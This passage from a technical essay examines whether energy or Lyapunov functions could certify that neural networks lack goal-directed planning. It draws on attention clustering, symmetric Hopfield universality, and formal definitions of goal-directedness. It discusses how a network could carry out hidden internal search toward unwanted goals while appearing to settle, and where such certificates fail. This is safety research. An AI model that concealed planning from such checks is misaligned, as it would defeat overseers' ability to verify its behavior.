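If all the tokens start in the same half of the sphere, they converge exponentially fast. Random tokens almost surely start that way if there are no more tokens than dimensions.

This is about as strong a proof of settling as one could hope for. But the settled state is useless, because once all the token vectors are equal, they can't be used to tell one word of the text from another. Engineers call a milder form of this effect oversmoothing and try to prevent it. A transformer that reached this attractor would have failed at its task, so any useful computation has to happen before the tokens get there.

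### Two tokens on a circle

How long the way is depends heavily on β. Take two tokens on a circle, separated by an angle θ. Each gives the other the attention weight exp(β cos θ) / (exp(β) + exp(β cos θ)), and the sideways part of the pull is that weight times sin θ. Both tokens move, so the angle shrinks at the rate

−dθ/dt = 2 sin θ exp(β cos θ) / (exp(β) + exp(β cos θ)).

At 90 degrees this equals 2/(exp(β) + 1). Integrating the equation gives the time the tokens need to close from 90 to 60 degrees.

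| β | Rate at 90° (radians per unit of time) | Time from 90° to 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 0.00025 | 455 |

The theorem guarantees the same end state in all three rows. Even if each layer counted as a full unit of time, a transformer with 100 layers and β = 9 would stop while its tokens were still almost at right angles to each other, so the proven end state would be irrelevant to its answer.

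In a long text, many weak attractions add up, so the pull on each token is stronger than the two-token case suggests. Rigollet reports a sharp threshold for n tokens that all have the same inner product ρ with one another, when β = γ log n and n is very large. The threshold is γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below it, the outputs of a single attention layer all point the same way, while above it they keep their original inner product. For tokens at 60 degrees to one another, ρ is 0.5 and the threshold is γ = 2. Some models built for long texts increase β in proportion to log n, which helps to keep tokens apart.

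The placement of normalization also changes how fast the tokens converge. When the model rescales tokens after attention, 1 − ρ eventually shrinks like e^(−2t). When it rescales them before attention, as GPT and LLaMA models do, 1 − ρ shrinks only like 1/t². At t = 10, e^(−2t) is about two billionths and 1/t² is one hundredth. The tokens converge in both cases, so a theorem about the limit alone would not show this difference.

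### Plateaus in the energy

Rigollet describes a theorem for large β about many tokens that start in several well-separated groups. Within a time of order β, each group contracts into a tight cluster. The clusters then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β before merging one pair at a time. While they stay apart, the configuration is metastable. The slope of the energy is of order e^(−cβ) for some positive constant c, so the tokens barely move even though the energy is not at a minimum.

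A plot of the energy over time looks like a descending staircase, with long flat stretches and a sudden drop whenever two clusters merge. In the limit of very large β, the closest pair of clusters merges before any other moves noticeably. Someone who waited for the energy to stop falling would mistake the first flat stretch for convergence.

The model probably does its useful work during these plateaus. Rigollet notes that several clusters let a transformer represent far more than a single cluster would, and that researchers typically see several in practice. The plateaus are therefore the relevant states for certification. The energy function can be used to prove that the tokens eventually leave them, but the clusters the tokens occupy at layer 40 depend on the text and on the tokens' starting positions.

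Clusters can become permanent if the model is infinitely large. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, studied a version with discrete layers, N tokens in N dimensions, and no attention from a token to itself. If every cluster holds at least two tokens and stays clearly separated from the others, attention between clusters vanishes as N grows, and the clusters become fixed points. At finite N, a little attention between clusters remains, and they slowly merge. Their lifetime is proportional to exp(β√N Δ)/N, where Δ measures the separation. For β = 1 and Δ = 1, going from 256 tokens to 1,024 multiplies the lifetime by about two million. Simulations with 512 to 2,048 tokens agreed with this scaling.

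The same equations can therefore lead to opposite final states, depending on which limit is taken first. The tokens can merge if time goes to infinity first, but the clusters last forever if N does. In a real transformer, both time and N are finite, so a developer can't tell from either limit what the model will do at its last layer.

### Several stable states

The results above assume that the value matrix V is the identity. More generally, an eigenvector of V is a direction that V stretches by a factor (the eigenvalue) without turning it. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) treats layers as separate steps and assumes a symmetric V whose largest eigenvalue is positive and belongs to a single direction. The state in which all tokens point in that direction, or all in the opposite direction, is locally stable, while alignment with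 any other eigenvector is unstable.

A single head can also have stable states in which some tokens sit at one pole and the rest at the opposite pole. These states seem to be rare. In a simulation with ten tokens in three dimensions, the tokens returned to such a state after a very small push, but a slightly larger one sent two of them across to the other pole. Altafini had earlier found several coexisting stable states in continuous time as well.

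The proof methods limit how a certificate could use these results. For uniform attention, in which every token weighs every other equally, Altafini gives a Lyapunov function for sufficiently small steps and derives the bound on step size from a second-order approximation. When attention depends on the tokens, Altafini linearizes the dynamics around each resting state. This proves stability against small enough disturbances but does not identify a region of starting states that converge to the resting state. According to Altafini, calculating these regions, or basins, for the two-pole states is prohibitively difficult.

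The energy argument relied on tokens influencing each other, but under causal masking, earlier tokens affect later ones and not the reverse. The first token attends only to itself and moves to the leading eigenvector of V or its opposite. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that, when V has distinct positive eigenvalues, all later tokens also move to one of these two points from almost every starting configuration. Yi (2026) disproved this in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* with a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

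In Yi's example, V stretches the horizontal direction by 8 and the vertical direction by 3. The first token rests at (1, 0) and the second at (−0.8, 0.6). The query and key matrices are such that the second token gives a third of its attention to the first token and two thirds to itself. It therefore receives

⅓ (8, 0) + ⅔ (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2),

which is exactly twice its own position. The pull has no sideways part, so the token stays where it is. If it drifts a little, its attention to itself changes in a way that brings it back. In 20,000 simulated runs from random starts, about 38% ended with the second token away from both poles. Yi also built a stable state of three tokens in three different directions, each at least 90 degrees from the others. Both states remain attracting in discrete layers, whatever the step size.

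Yi's results are less favorable to a certificate than the clustering theorem. The tokens' final positions depend on V, the queries and keys, and the starting positions. Agreement is again the only stable outcome if the largest eigenvalue belongs to two or more independent directions and V stretches every other direction less, but a small change in the weights can break that tie between eigenvalues. Yi states that the theorems do not predict how many clusters a given language model forms.

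### A check against learned weights

Most transformers have different weights in each layer, so none of these theorems applies to them directly. ALBERT, a language model that reuses one set of weights in every layer, comes closer. Altafini took the learned attention weights of ALBERT-large, which has 24 layers and 16 heads, removed the feed-forward blocks and simplified the normalization. In 1,000 runs with ten tokens each, the distances between tokens shrank quickly. The tokens also turned toward the predicted direction or its opposite, but had not fully aligned by layer 24. The theorem requires symmetric weights and ALBERT's are not symmetric, so the experiment supports an extension of the theorem that Altafini argues for but does not fully prove.

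Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, ran the same kind of test on all four sizes of ALBERT. In the smallest, the two largest eigenvalues are almost equal (3.86 and 3.77), and the tokens often did not converge to one direction within the model's 12 layers. They typically did when the researchers extended the run to 60 layers.

In the two largest models, the leading eigenvalues are complex, so the tokens should keep rotating in a plane and never come to rest. This rules out a strict energy function, as it did for the two-unit network that cycled. But the rotation is slow. The eigenvalue for ALBERT-xlarge, 1.549 ± 0.060i, implies a turn of about 1.3 degrees per layer, or some 270 layers for a full circle. Proving that the tokens eventually settle, or that they never do, would therefore be equally uninformative about their behavior within the model's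 actual depth.

Li and Altafini also tested BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, whose weights vary by layer. Nearly every layer turned the tokens slightly toward a direction specific to that layer. Because the direction changed from one layer to the next, the effect did not build up, and the tokens stayed only weakly aligned at every depth. The end state from the theorems did not appear in these models, which are much closer to current ones than ALBERT is.

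### Adding the feed-forward block

The tests on learned weights left out the feed-forward blocks, which are hard to fit into an energy function. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) adds a feed-forward block to the sphere model. The motion still follows the slope of an energy if and only if each hidden unit in the block has output weights proportional to its input weights. The Energy Transformer has a similar restriction. Ordinary training adjusts the two sets separately and does not constrain them to stay proportional.

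When the condition does hold and the tokens attract one another, the energy is lowest when all the tokens are at one point, and the feed-forward weights alone determine where that point can be. The global minimum is therefore the same for every text, so it cannot be used to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one.

*Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) dropped the condition and gave each layer random feed-forward weights, as in a network before training. In the limit of many wide layers, the feed-forward blocks act as random noise shared by all the tokens. If this noise is strong enough relative to attention, the energy falls exponentially on average. This does not rule out individual runs in which the energy rises. The result also applies to random weights, while any unwanted goal would come from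 training.

### Token vectors and outcomes

Even a proof of exactly which clusters a trained transformer's tokens form for every text would still concern positions in the model's internal space. To produce a word, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a readout matrix, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. If a model whose readout matrix is separate from its embedding matrix answers loan applications with "approve" or "reject", swapping the two rows that score these words would reverse its decision on any given application. Every token would still follow the same path through the layers, with the same energy and the same clusters.

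Li and Altafini's experiments show how little one can learn about outcomes from an attractor. By changing one matrix in the last layer of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, they made the tokens align with a direction they chose, and the same mathematics applied whichever direction they picked. To learn whether a direction stands for something harmful, one would have to examine the readout and then the effects of the resulting words on readers or on software that executes them, and the energy of the token dynamics contains no information about either.

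## Theorems on computing power: what a network with an energy function can still do

A network with an energy function can run any program that halts and fits in its memory. The networks with proven energy functions have looked simple so far. The two-plan network stops after one or two flips, and tokens on a sphere drift together until they are indistinguishable. If an energy function always kept a network this simple, having one would be good evidence against goal-directed behavior, because planning takes more computation than coming to rest.

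### Every bounded system has a Lyapunov function

Lyapunov functions are common. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) presents Charles Conley's theorem from the 1970s that every continuous flow on a compact metric space has a complete Lyapunov function. The same holds for a continuous rule applied repeatedly. For states described by finitely many numbers, "compact" means that the set of states is bounded and includes its boundary. A network whose activities all stay between 0 and 1 therefore has such a function under any fixed input, regardless of its weights or what its developers trained it to do.

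The function has to strictly decrease only at states outside the chain recurrent set, which Norton defines by allowing a small push after each step. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with pushes smaller than ε, however small ε is. Fixed points and states on cycles belong to the set because the system returns to them without any pushes. Two states in the set have the same value exactly when arbitrarily small pushes can take the system from each to the other.

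In one of Norton's examples, the set is the whole space. The rule sends each angle θ on a circle to θ + α cos²θ, where α is a positive number below ½. The top and bottom of the circle are fixed points, and every other point moves counterclockwise toward the next fixed point, so every trajectory settles. But a tiny push past the top sends the state down the left side, and another past the bottom sends it back up the right side. A continuous Lyapunov function cannot rise as the state moves down one side or up the other, so it must be constant. If cos θ replaces cos²θ, both sides lead to the top, and the function falls everywhere except at the two fixed points.

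A complete Lyapunov function is also of little help to a certifier because its construction requires already knowing every attractor and its basin. For each attractor, Norton takes a function that is 0 on the attractor, is 1 on every state outside its basin, and decreases along trajectories in between, then adds these functions with shrinking weights. The values are also partly arbitrary. For a ball in a bowl with two hollows, one complete Lyapunov function can give the left hollow the lower value and another can give it to the right, so a low value does not show that the system favors a state.

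### Planning a route with an energy function

Hopfield's energy is more informative than this because its formula comes directly from the weights and its value falls whenever the state changes, but it hardly restricts what a network can compute.

For example, a robot might have to find its way through a building with 20 rooms, where some doors open only one way. The network has one binary unit for each room, and all units update together. If a door leads from room A to room B, unit B excites unit A. A one-way door gives no weight in the other direction, so the weights are asymmetric. A unit switches on as soon as one of its inputs is on, and stays on because it excites itself.

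At the start, only the destination's unit is on. After one step, the units of all rooms one door away are also on, then those of rooms two doors away, and so on. The robot finds a shortest route from any room by always moving to the neighboring room whose unit came on first. The search ends within 19 steps, because there are only 20 units and none ever switches off.

*Continuous-Time Symmetric Hopfield Nets Are Computationally Universal* (Šíma and Orponen, 2003) proves that a symmetric network can reproduce this search, along with every other computation by binary neurons that eventually stops. The original network can have any number n of neurons, which update together, and its weights can be asymmetric. The symmetric network needs only 18n + 7 continuous units, or 367 for the building example. It has a Hopfield-type energy function, which decreases until the network comes to rest.

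That function contains no information about where the robot is going. A new destination changes which unit is on at the start but not the weights, so the formula for the energy stays the same. If every room is reachable from every other, the search also ends in the same state for every destination, with all 20 room units on. Only the order in which the units came on depends on the destination, and a certificate about resting states would miss that order.

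### Sending signals one way through two-way connections

A symmetric network can imitate an asymmetric one, even though any unit that influences another is equally influenced in return. *Some Afterthoughts on Hopfield Networks* (Šíma, Orponen and Antti-Poika, 1999) describes the version of the method that is easiest to follow, in which binary units all update at the same time.

Three units replace each neuron j. Unit qⱼ holds the neuron's present value, pⱼ computes the next value, and rⱼ carries the result back to qⱼ. The weight from neuron i to neuron j goes on the connection between qᵢ and pⱼ, while the weight from j to i goes on a separate connection, between qⱼ and pᵢ. Each connection is symmetric, yet the two weights can differ. A clock keeps the p units from disturbing the q units in return. Each round has four steps:

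1. The p units compute the new values from the q units, which hold their old values by exciting themselves.
2. The r units copy the new values. Strong inhibition from the clock then silences the p units and clears the q units.
3. The q units copy the new values from the r units, while the p units stay silent.
4. The clock's pulse ends, and the q units are ready for the next round.

The clock must itself be symmetric, so it cannot tick forever, but it only has to outlast the computation. A network of n binary neurons has 2ⁿ states, and if it converges, it never returns to a state it has left, so it stops within 2ⁿ steps. A binary counter with slightly more than n bits supplies enough pulses. When all its lower bits are on, the next bit switches on, and a helper unit resets the lower bits to zero. A second helper unit then cancels the first one's effect so that the lower bits can count again.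 The idea goes back to Goles and Martinez's slowly converging networks.

*Energy-Based Computation with Symmetric Hopfield Nets* (Šíma, 2003) describes this counter as an internal source of energy. The weight in a grandfather clock is also one. It only ever descends, and as it does, it can drive the hands, chimes or a music box. Measuring the weight's height would show roughly how long the clock could keep running, but not what tune it was playing.

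The continuous network follows the same plan with more units per neuron. Šíma and Orponen (1999), in *A Continuous-Time Hopfield Net Simulation of Discrete Neural Networks*, start the lowest bit of the counter with a small bias ε. Its activity then grows as e^(εt) − 1 and is almost fully on after a time of about 0.69/ε. A small ε makes the network slow but keeps its steps in order. In the 2003 version, a computation of t* steps takes a time proportional to t*/ε, provided that

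w_max · 2^(12n) ≤ ε · 2^(1/ε),

where w_max is the largest weight of the original network. For 20 neurons and a largest weight of 1, 1/ε has to be at least about 248. The cost of each step therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, which is modest.

### Programs that fit in a limited memory

The theorem also covers ordinary programs. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited memory tape. If the amount of tape it uses grows at most polynomially with the length n of its input, for example as n², then a family of symmetric networks can simulate it, with one network for each input length. The number of units per network also grows polynomially with n.

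Programs of this kind include solvers for classical planning problems, in which n yes-or-no facts describe the world, each action changes some of the facts, and the solver must decide whether a sequence of actions leads to a goal. The solver does not have to store all 2ⁿ possible states, which would be far too many when n is 100. To check whether a plan of at most 2ᵏ actions leads from state A to state B, it tries every possible halfway state M in turn. For each M, it checks whether plans of at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ actions lead from A to M and from M to B, and it splits those shorter problems in the same way.

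The shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, and n levels of splitting are enough. The solver stores one halfway state of n bits at each level, so it needs about n² bits plus some bookkeeping. With 100 facts, that is little more than 10,000 bits. After confirming that a plan exists, the solver can find the first action by trying each one and checking how far the goal is from the resulting state. Such a solver always halts, although it could run for longer than the age of the universe. A planner with more memory can be much faster, as in the building, where every state had its own unit.

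A network can therefore search over sequences of actions and select one that reaches a goal while its energy falls the whole time. This is the internal search that concerned Hubinger and colleagues, so having an energy function does not rule out that a network plans. Šíma and Orponen chose every weight by design, however, and whether training produces networks that plan is an empirical question.

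### What symmetry rules out

Symmetry prevents a continuous network running on its own from oscillating forever, so such a network cannot faithfully imitate even one binary neuron that keeps switching on and off. Šíma and Orponen tested their construction on a ring of three neurons around which a single signal circles endlessly. The symmetric network reproduced eight steps (2³), which is all that a clock for three neurons provides. A ring of 50 neurons would get about a quadrillion steps, which no practical test could distinguish from endless circling.

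The size of the weights is a more practical restriction. Each bit of the counter must outweigh all the lower ones, so the weights grow exponentially with the number of bits. If a binary symmetric network has integer weights and biases whose absolute values add up to W, its energy lies between −W and W. If units update one at a time and have no self-connections, each flip lowers the energy by at least 1, so the network settles within 2W flips. A network with small weights therefore settles quickly and can carry out only short computations.

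*Computational Resources in Neural Network Models* (Šíma, 2008) collects results on how such restrictions affect computing power. In the first two rows of the table, each input length may have its own network, and the number of units grows polynomially with that length.

| Symmetric network | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Binary units, weights of any size | Everything computable in polynomial memory |
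| Binary units, weights of polynomial size | Everything computable in polynomial time |
| One fixed network of binary units that reads an input of any length bit by bit | Less than finite automata can |
| One fixed network of continuous units with an external clock | Everything a Turing machine can |

Trained networks usually have weights of limited size and precision, so the second row describes them better than the first. That row still includes the route search and every other planning method that runs in polynomial time.

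The third row describes a real weakness. A finite automaton can process an endless stream of input with a fixed number of internal states, but a fixed symmetric network of binary units can do this only for some tasks. Šíma and Orponen's theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns a network that receives all its input at the start and then runs undisturbed.

### Exponentially long transients

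The internal clock also shows how slowly a network with an energy function can settle. Šíma and Orponen (2003) proved in *Exponential Transients in Continuous-Time Liapunov Systems* that symmetric continuous networks can take time exponential in their number of units to settle. This makes them less promising as fast solvers for optimization problems, a use that engineers had proposed. The binary networks of Goles and Martinez also take exponentially many steps, on the order of 2^(n/3) when all n units update together.

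Continuous networks can take even longer to settle than binary networks of the same size, measured by the number of bits M needed to write down their weights. A binary symmetric network always settles within about 2^(c√M) steps, for some constant c. Šíma and colleagues found continuous networks whose settling time has an exponent that grows almost in proportion to M.

These results are worst cases. Šíma also cites a result by Komlós and Paturi that, under reasonable assumptions, the average number of simultaneous updates before a binary network settles grows only as log log n, so even a million units settle in a handful of steps on average. A network will probably not contain a long-running clock unless someone has arranged its weights to create one, but a certificate that must cover every permitted choice of weights cannot rely on this.

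The length of the transient matters for certification because a longer transient can contain a longer program. Its intermediate results also matter, because they can affect the world if anything reads the units while they are still changing. The robot in the building, for example, acts on the order in which the units come on, before the network has settled.

### An external clock

An input that keeps changing removes the need for an internal clock. In *Some Afterthoughts on Hopfield Networks*, Šíma and colleagues add a single input line to a symmetric network of continuous units that update together in discrete steps. The line carries an endless sequence of zeros and ones. With the right sequence, a symmetric network of 3n + 8 units can simulate any asymmetric network of n such units. Since asymmetric networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, symmetric networks with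 this input can too. According to Šíma, 886 asymmetric units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program, so the symmetric version would have 2,666 units.

The theorem also specifies which clock sequences work. Without a clock signal, a symmetric network with simultaneous updates ends in a fixed point or a cycle of two states. A clock can prevent this unless its sequence eventually stays constant or alternates between two values. Equivalently, the sequence must contain infinitely many groups of three consecutive bits in which the first and third differ, such as 001 or 110. The repeating sequence 001100110011… meets this condition, and so does almost any irregular signal.

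Agents and language models easily meet this requirement, because the inputs they receive as they run vary much more than it demands. If the hidden activity carries over from one input to the next, a network that would settle under each fixed input can compute indefinitely, just as alternating inputs could keep the two-plan network switching.

Full Turing universality is an idealization, though, because it requires units that store numbers with unlimited precision. Šíma notes that any noise in the activity reduces such networks to the power of finite automata at most. Real computers also have finite memory. The results about limited memory are therefore more relevant to real networks, and the computing power they establish is enough for planning.

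### Tao's potential wells

A related theorem by the mathematician Terence Tao concerns a ball in a bowl without friction. Tao (2017), in *On the Universality of Potential Well Dynamics*, considers a particle that moves through a space of many dimensions according to

d²x/dt² = −∇U(x),

where U is the height of the landscape. Tao proved that there is a landscape in which the particle's motion can simulate any Turing machine. The starting position and velocity encode the machine and its input. The particle enters a particular region of states if and only if the machine halts with a particular output.

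The proof first encodes a universal machine as a smooth, reversible map on a compact space, then turns repeated application of the map into a continuous flow. A theorem by John Nash allows this flow to be placed in ordinary space so that some landscape produces the required accelerations. For a flow without fixed points on a compact space, this is possible only if there is a rule that assigns a number to each possible velocity at each state, is positive for the flow's own velocity, and changes along the flow only by the gradient of some function. Robert Bryant found a flow on a torus for which no such rule exists, so potential wells cannot reproduce all smooth dynamics.

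Tao's theorem is not evidence about Hopfield networks, because the particle's total energy, ½|dx/dt|² + U(x), stays constant, whereas a Hopfield network loses energy until it comes to rest. González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025) point out in *Universality in Computable Dynamical Systems* that the theorem's condition implies that the flows Tao embeds have nonzero velocity everywhere. Friction would slow the particle and destroy the computation.

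Still, the total energy never increases, so it satisfies the bare definition of a Lyapunov function. If the landscape rises without limit in every direction, a proof of a few lines using the energy also shows that the particle stays in a bounded region. But no algorithm can determine, for every starting state, whether the particle enters a given forbidden set inside that region, because such an algorithm would also determine which Turing machines halt. Tao notes that one could even construct a starting state from which the particle enters the set if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the prime numbers, is false.

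## Whether descending an energy function is itself pursuing a goal

Some networks plan a route while their energy falls, but descending the energy function might itself count as pursuing a goal. If a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is pursuing a goal, then so is every network that settles, and an energy function could never prove that a network has no goals. A definition of goal-directedness that excludes the ball has to name something the ball lacks. Researchers have proposed definitions based on convergence, on optimality, and on how well attributing goals to a system predicts its behavior.

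### Convergence despite disturbances

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that computes √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone changes the current estimate slightly, the next steps bring it back toward √2. A satellite does not qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap does not qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but does not bring back water that gets out, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

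By this definition, an energy function with wide basins is evidence for optimization. If the energy strictly falls everywhere except at isolated fixed points, the network moves from a large set of states to a few, and it returns after any push that leaves it in the same basin. Hopfield's memory network does this when it recovers a stored pattern from a corrupted version. Having a Lyapunov function is much weaker evidence, since by Conley's theorem every bounded system with continuous dynamics has one.

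Many people would object that the definition includes passive systems. The temperature of an unevenly heated metal bar evens out whatever the starting pattern, but nobody would say that the bar is trying to achieve this. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system and treats optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot that moves the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with more kinds of disturbance, because the robot would lift the ball over a barrier that stops it from rolling. The robot is also easy to retarget, since changing a few memory cells would make it take the ball somewhere else, whereas no microscopic change to the ball would do that. Networks with an energy function are closer to the robot in this respect, because changing one bias in the two-plan network changed the plan it settled on.

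The size of a basin also depends on how we describe the system. Suppose we give a network a thousand extra state variables that decay to zero and influence nothing else. The old energy plus the squares of the new variables is a valid energy function for the enlarged system. The basin gains a thousand dimensions and the target set gains none, so the network looks like a far stronger optimizer although its original variables behave as before.

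Some optimizers, however, have no trajectory. The function ax² − 2bx, with a positive, is lowest at x = b/a. A program can approach this point step by step or compute it directly by dividing b by a. The division involves no estimate that could be disturbed and no energy that falls. Similarly, a network without feedback could return the best of several plans in a single pass. It would have no hidden dynamics for an energy function to describe, but its answer could be just as harmful.

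One reply is to consider a larger system that includes whoever carries out the plan and corrects for mishaps. Flint's examples are whole physical systems, such as builders together with their materials and the building site. But then the energy of the hidden activity describes only one part of the system, as in the maze with the doors.

### Optimal for some cost

A controller is a rule that chooses an action u from the present state x. Optimal control usually looks for the controller that minimizes a given cost. Inverse optimality reverses this by starting with a controller and looking for a cost that it minimizes. Kalman posed this problem for linear systems in 1964. Krstić and Tsiotras (1999), in *Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a Rigid Spacecraft*, report that the idea was later extended to nonlinear systems and then received little attention for a long time. Freeman and Kokotović revived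 it in the 1990s as a way to design controllers that withstand disturbances.

The simplest case is a system that moves exactly as the controller tells it to, dx/dt = u, with the controller u = −x. Let the cost be

J = ∫₀^∞ (x² + u²) dt,

which penalizes both distance from zero and effort. Since x² changes at the rate 2xu, we can write

x² + u² = (x + u)² − d(x²)/dt.

For any control that brings x to zero, integrating gives

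J = x(0)² + ∫₀^∞ (x + u)² dt.

The integral is never negative, and it is zero only if u = −x throughout, so the controller is optimal. The lowest possible cost from a starting state x is x². This lowest cost, called the value function, is also a Lyapunov function here, because it falls at the rate 2x² as the system runs.

The charge x on a capacitor draining through a resistor also follows dx/dt = −x, in suitable units. The trajectories are the same as before, and x² falls in the same way, but there is no controller and no control effort to minimize. Nobody could tell from the function x², or from any record of x, which of the two systems it came from.

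The controller's cost function is not unique either. If we multiply x² + u² by any positive weight R(x), the same calculation shows that u = −x is still optimal. For example, R(x) = 1 + x² changes the value function to x² + x⁴/2. Both value functions are Lyapunov functions for the same motion, so even someone who knew the system was a controller could not infer its purpose from that motion.

The general theorem covers systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u with f(0) = 0. For a single state variable and a single action, its conditions are as follows:

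- V is zero at x = 0, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as x does.
- R(x) is positive everywhere.
- Under the controller k(x) = −V′(x)g(x)/R(x), V strictly falls everywhere except at zero.

Then βk(x) is optimal for every β ≥ 2, with the cost

J = ∫₀^∞ [l(x) + R(x)u²] dt,

l(x) = −2βV′(f + gk) + β(β − 2)(V′g)²/R.

The function l is positive except at zero, so the cost penalizes both the state and the effort. Setting f = 0, g = 1, V = x²/4, R = 1 and β = 2 gives the example above.

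Krstić and Tsiotras used the theorem to design a controller that turns a spacecraft from almost upside down to the correct orientation. The design produced the cost function, which depends on the spacecraft's dynamics. The theorem's conditions exclude some controllers. Another controller stabilizes the spacecraft by canceling the nonlinear terms in its dynamics, but Krstić and Tsiotras say it has no obvious optimality properties.

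Hopfield networks with several memories don't meet the conditions, because the theorem assumes a single resting state. A similar result still holds for any network that moves straight down the slope of its energy, so that dx/dt = −∇E. If we treat the velocity as the action u, then

½ ∫ (|∇E|² + |u|²) dt = E(start) − E(end) + ½ ∫ |u + ∇E|² dt.

Among all the ways to reach the same resting state, descending the energy function minimizes an objective built from the energy itself. This holds whatever the network's weights are, so a certificate that the network optimizes nothing would be false. A certificate that it does not optimize some particular objective could be true, but it would be useful only if that objective described outcomes somebody cares about.

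### Rewiring the surroundings

Unlike the capacitor, the controller acts through a motor, whose effect could be changed. If someone reversed the motor, so that dx/dt = −u, the best controller for the cost x² + u² would become u = +x. A system that minimizes this cost and knows about the change would switch to the new rule, while one that kept to u = −x would drive x toward infinity.

Levine applies the same test to a thermostat. If the thermostat is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, its output stays on as the room gets colder. It pursues its set temperature only while the wiring stays the same. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a related definition from Kenton and colleagues, that an agent is a system that would act differently if it knew that its actions had different effects.

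Levine also describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about systems that pass this kind of test. Suppose a system chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. An experimenter sets the probability of that factor and tells the system what it is. A system that chooses well switches treatments at the probability where their expected benefits are equal, so the switching point reveals what its choices imply about each treatment. The theorem extends this to many variables. If the utility is known and the system does nearly as well as possible under a large family of changes, its choices determine an approximately correct causal model of everything relevant to the utility. The theorem covers only one-step decisions that do not alter the variables behind the utility, and it does not show whether or how the system represents the model internally.

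The energy function of a network's hidden activity does not include the motor, the heater or the patient, so it contains no information about what would happen after such a change. Under this definition, most passive systems clearly lack goals, so a certificate that goals are absent is meaningful. But the proof would have to cover every way the surroundings might change and what the network could learn about each change.

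### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. An observer starts with even odds that a system is a device, which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, or an agent, which acts to reach some goal. After watching its actions, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

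P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of those actions averaged over many possible agents, and D the same for many possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves through a grid with four colored balloons. The possible devices chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the next cell. The possible agents headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to one, because that balloon was so hard to reach by a simple rule.

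The result can depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one run, the triangle changed direction partway and went to a different balloon. The observer concluded that the triangle was almost certainly an agent if it allowed for agents that switch goals, and almost certainly a device if it didn't.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples. For a falling stone, Newton's laws are a simpler explanation than a desire to reach the ground, and such a desire would not explain the stone's curved path. For a thermostat, "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks a move without searching ahead. A full description of its mechanism is a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

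A Hopfield network is like the thermostat if the only goal we consider is lowering its energy. The energy formula contains the same weights as the update rule, so describing the network as pursuing that goal is no shorter than describing it as following the rule. A different goal, such as finding the shortest route, might give a much shorter description, but the formula wouldn't reveal it. Bayes' rule reduces the probability of an agent to zero only if the evidence rules out every possible agent, so this approach can provide evidence that there is no agent, but rarely proof.

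### Goal-directedness toward a particular outcome

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a narrower question. Given a candidate utility function, how much better can we predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues that utility than by guessing at random? For a single choice among n actions, they predict each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for how reliably the system pursues the utility. The score is

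max over β of the average of [log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1/n)].

In their main example, a mouse goes left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for random guesses. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

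The score is zero if the actions cannot affect the utility, and it does not change when the utility is rescaled. These properties make it a promising basis for a certificate. A settling ball makes no choices, so there is nothing to score, and a low score for a network has a definite meaning. For a known utility, the quantity to maximize is concave in β, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck below the true maximum. This method works in small simulated worlds but may take far too much computation in large ones.

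When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to search through many candidates. The search may miss the one that scores highest, so it gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness, whereas certifying that goal-directed behavior is absent requires an upper bound.

A system's goal-directedness score also depends on which variables are used to define the goal. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so MacDermott and colleagues would not score a language model on the text it outputs. The score may be misleadingly low if the system steers toward something nobody thought to measure.

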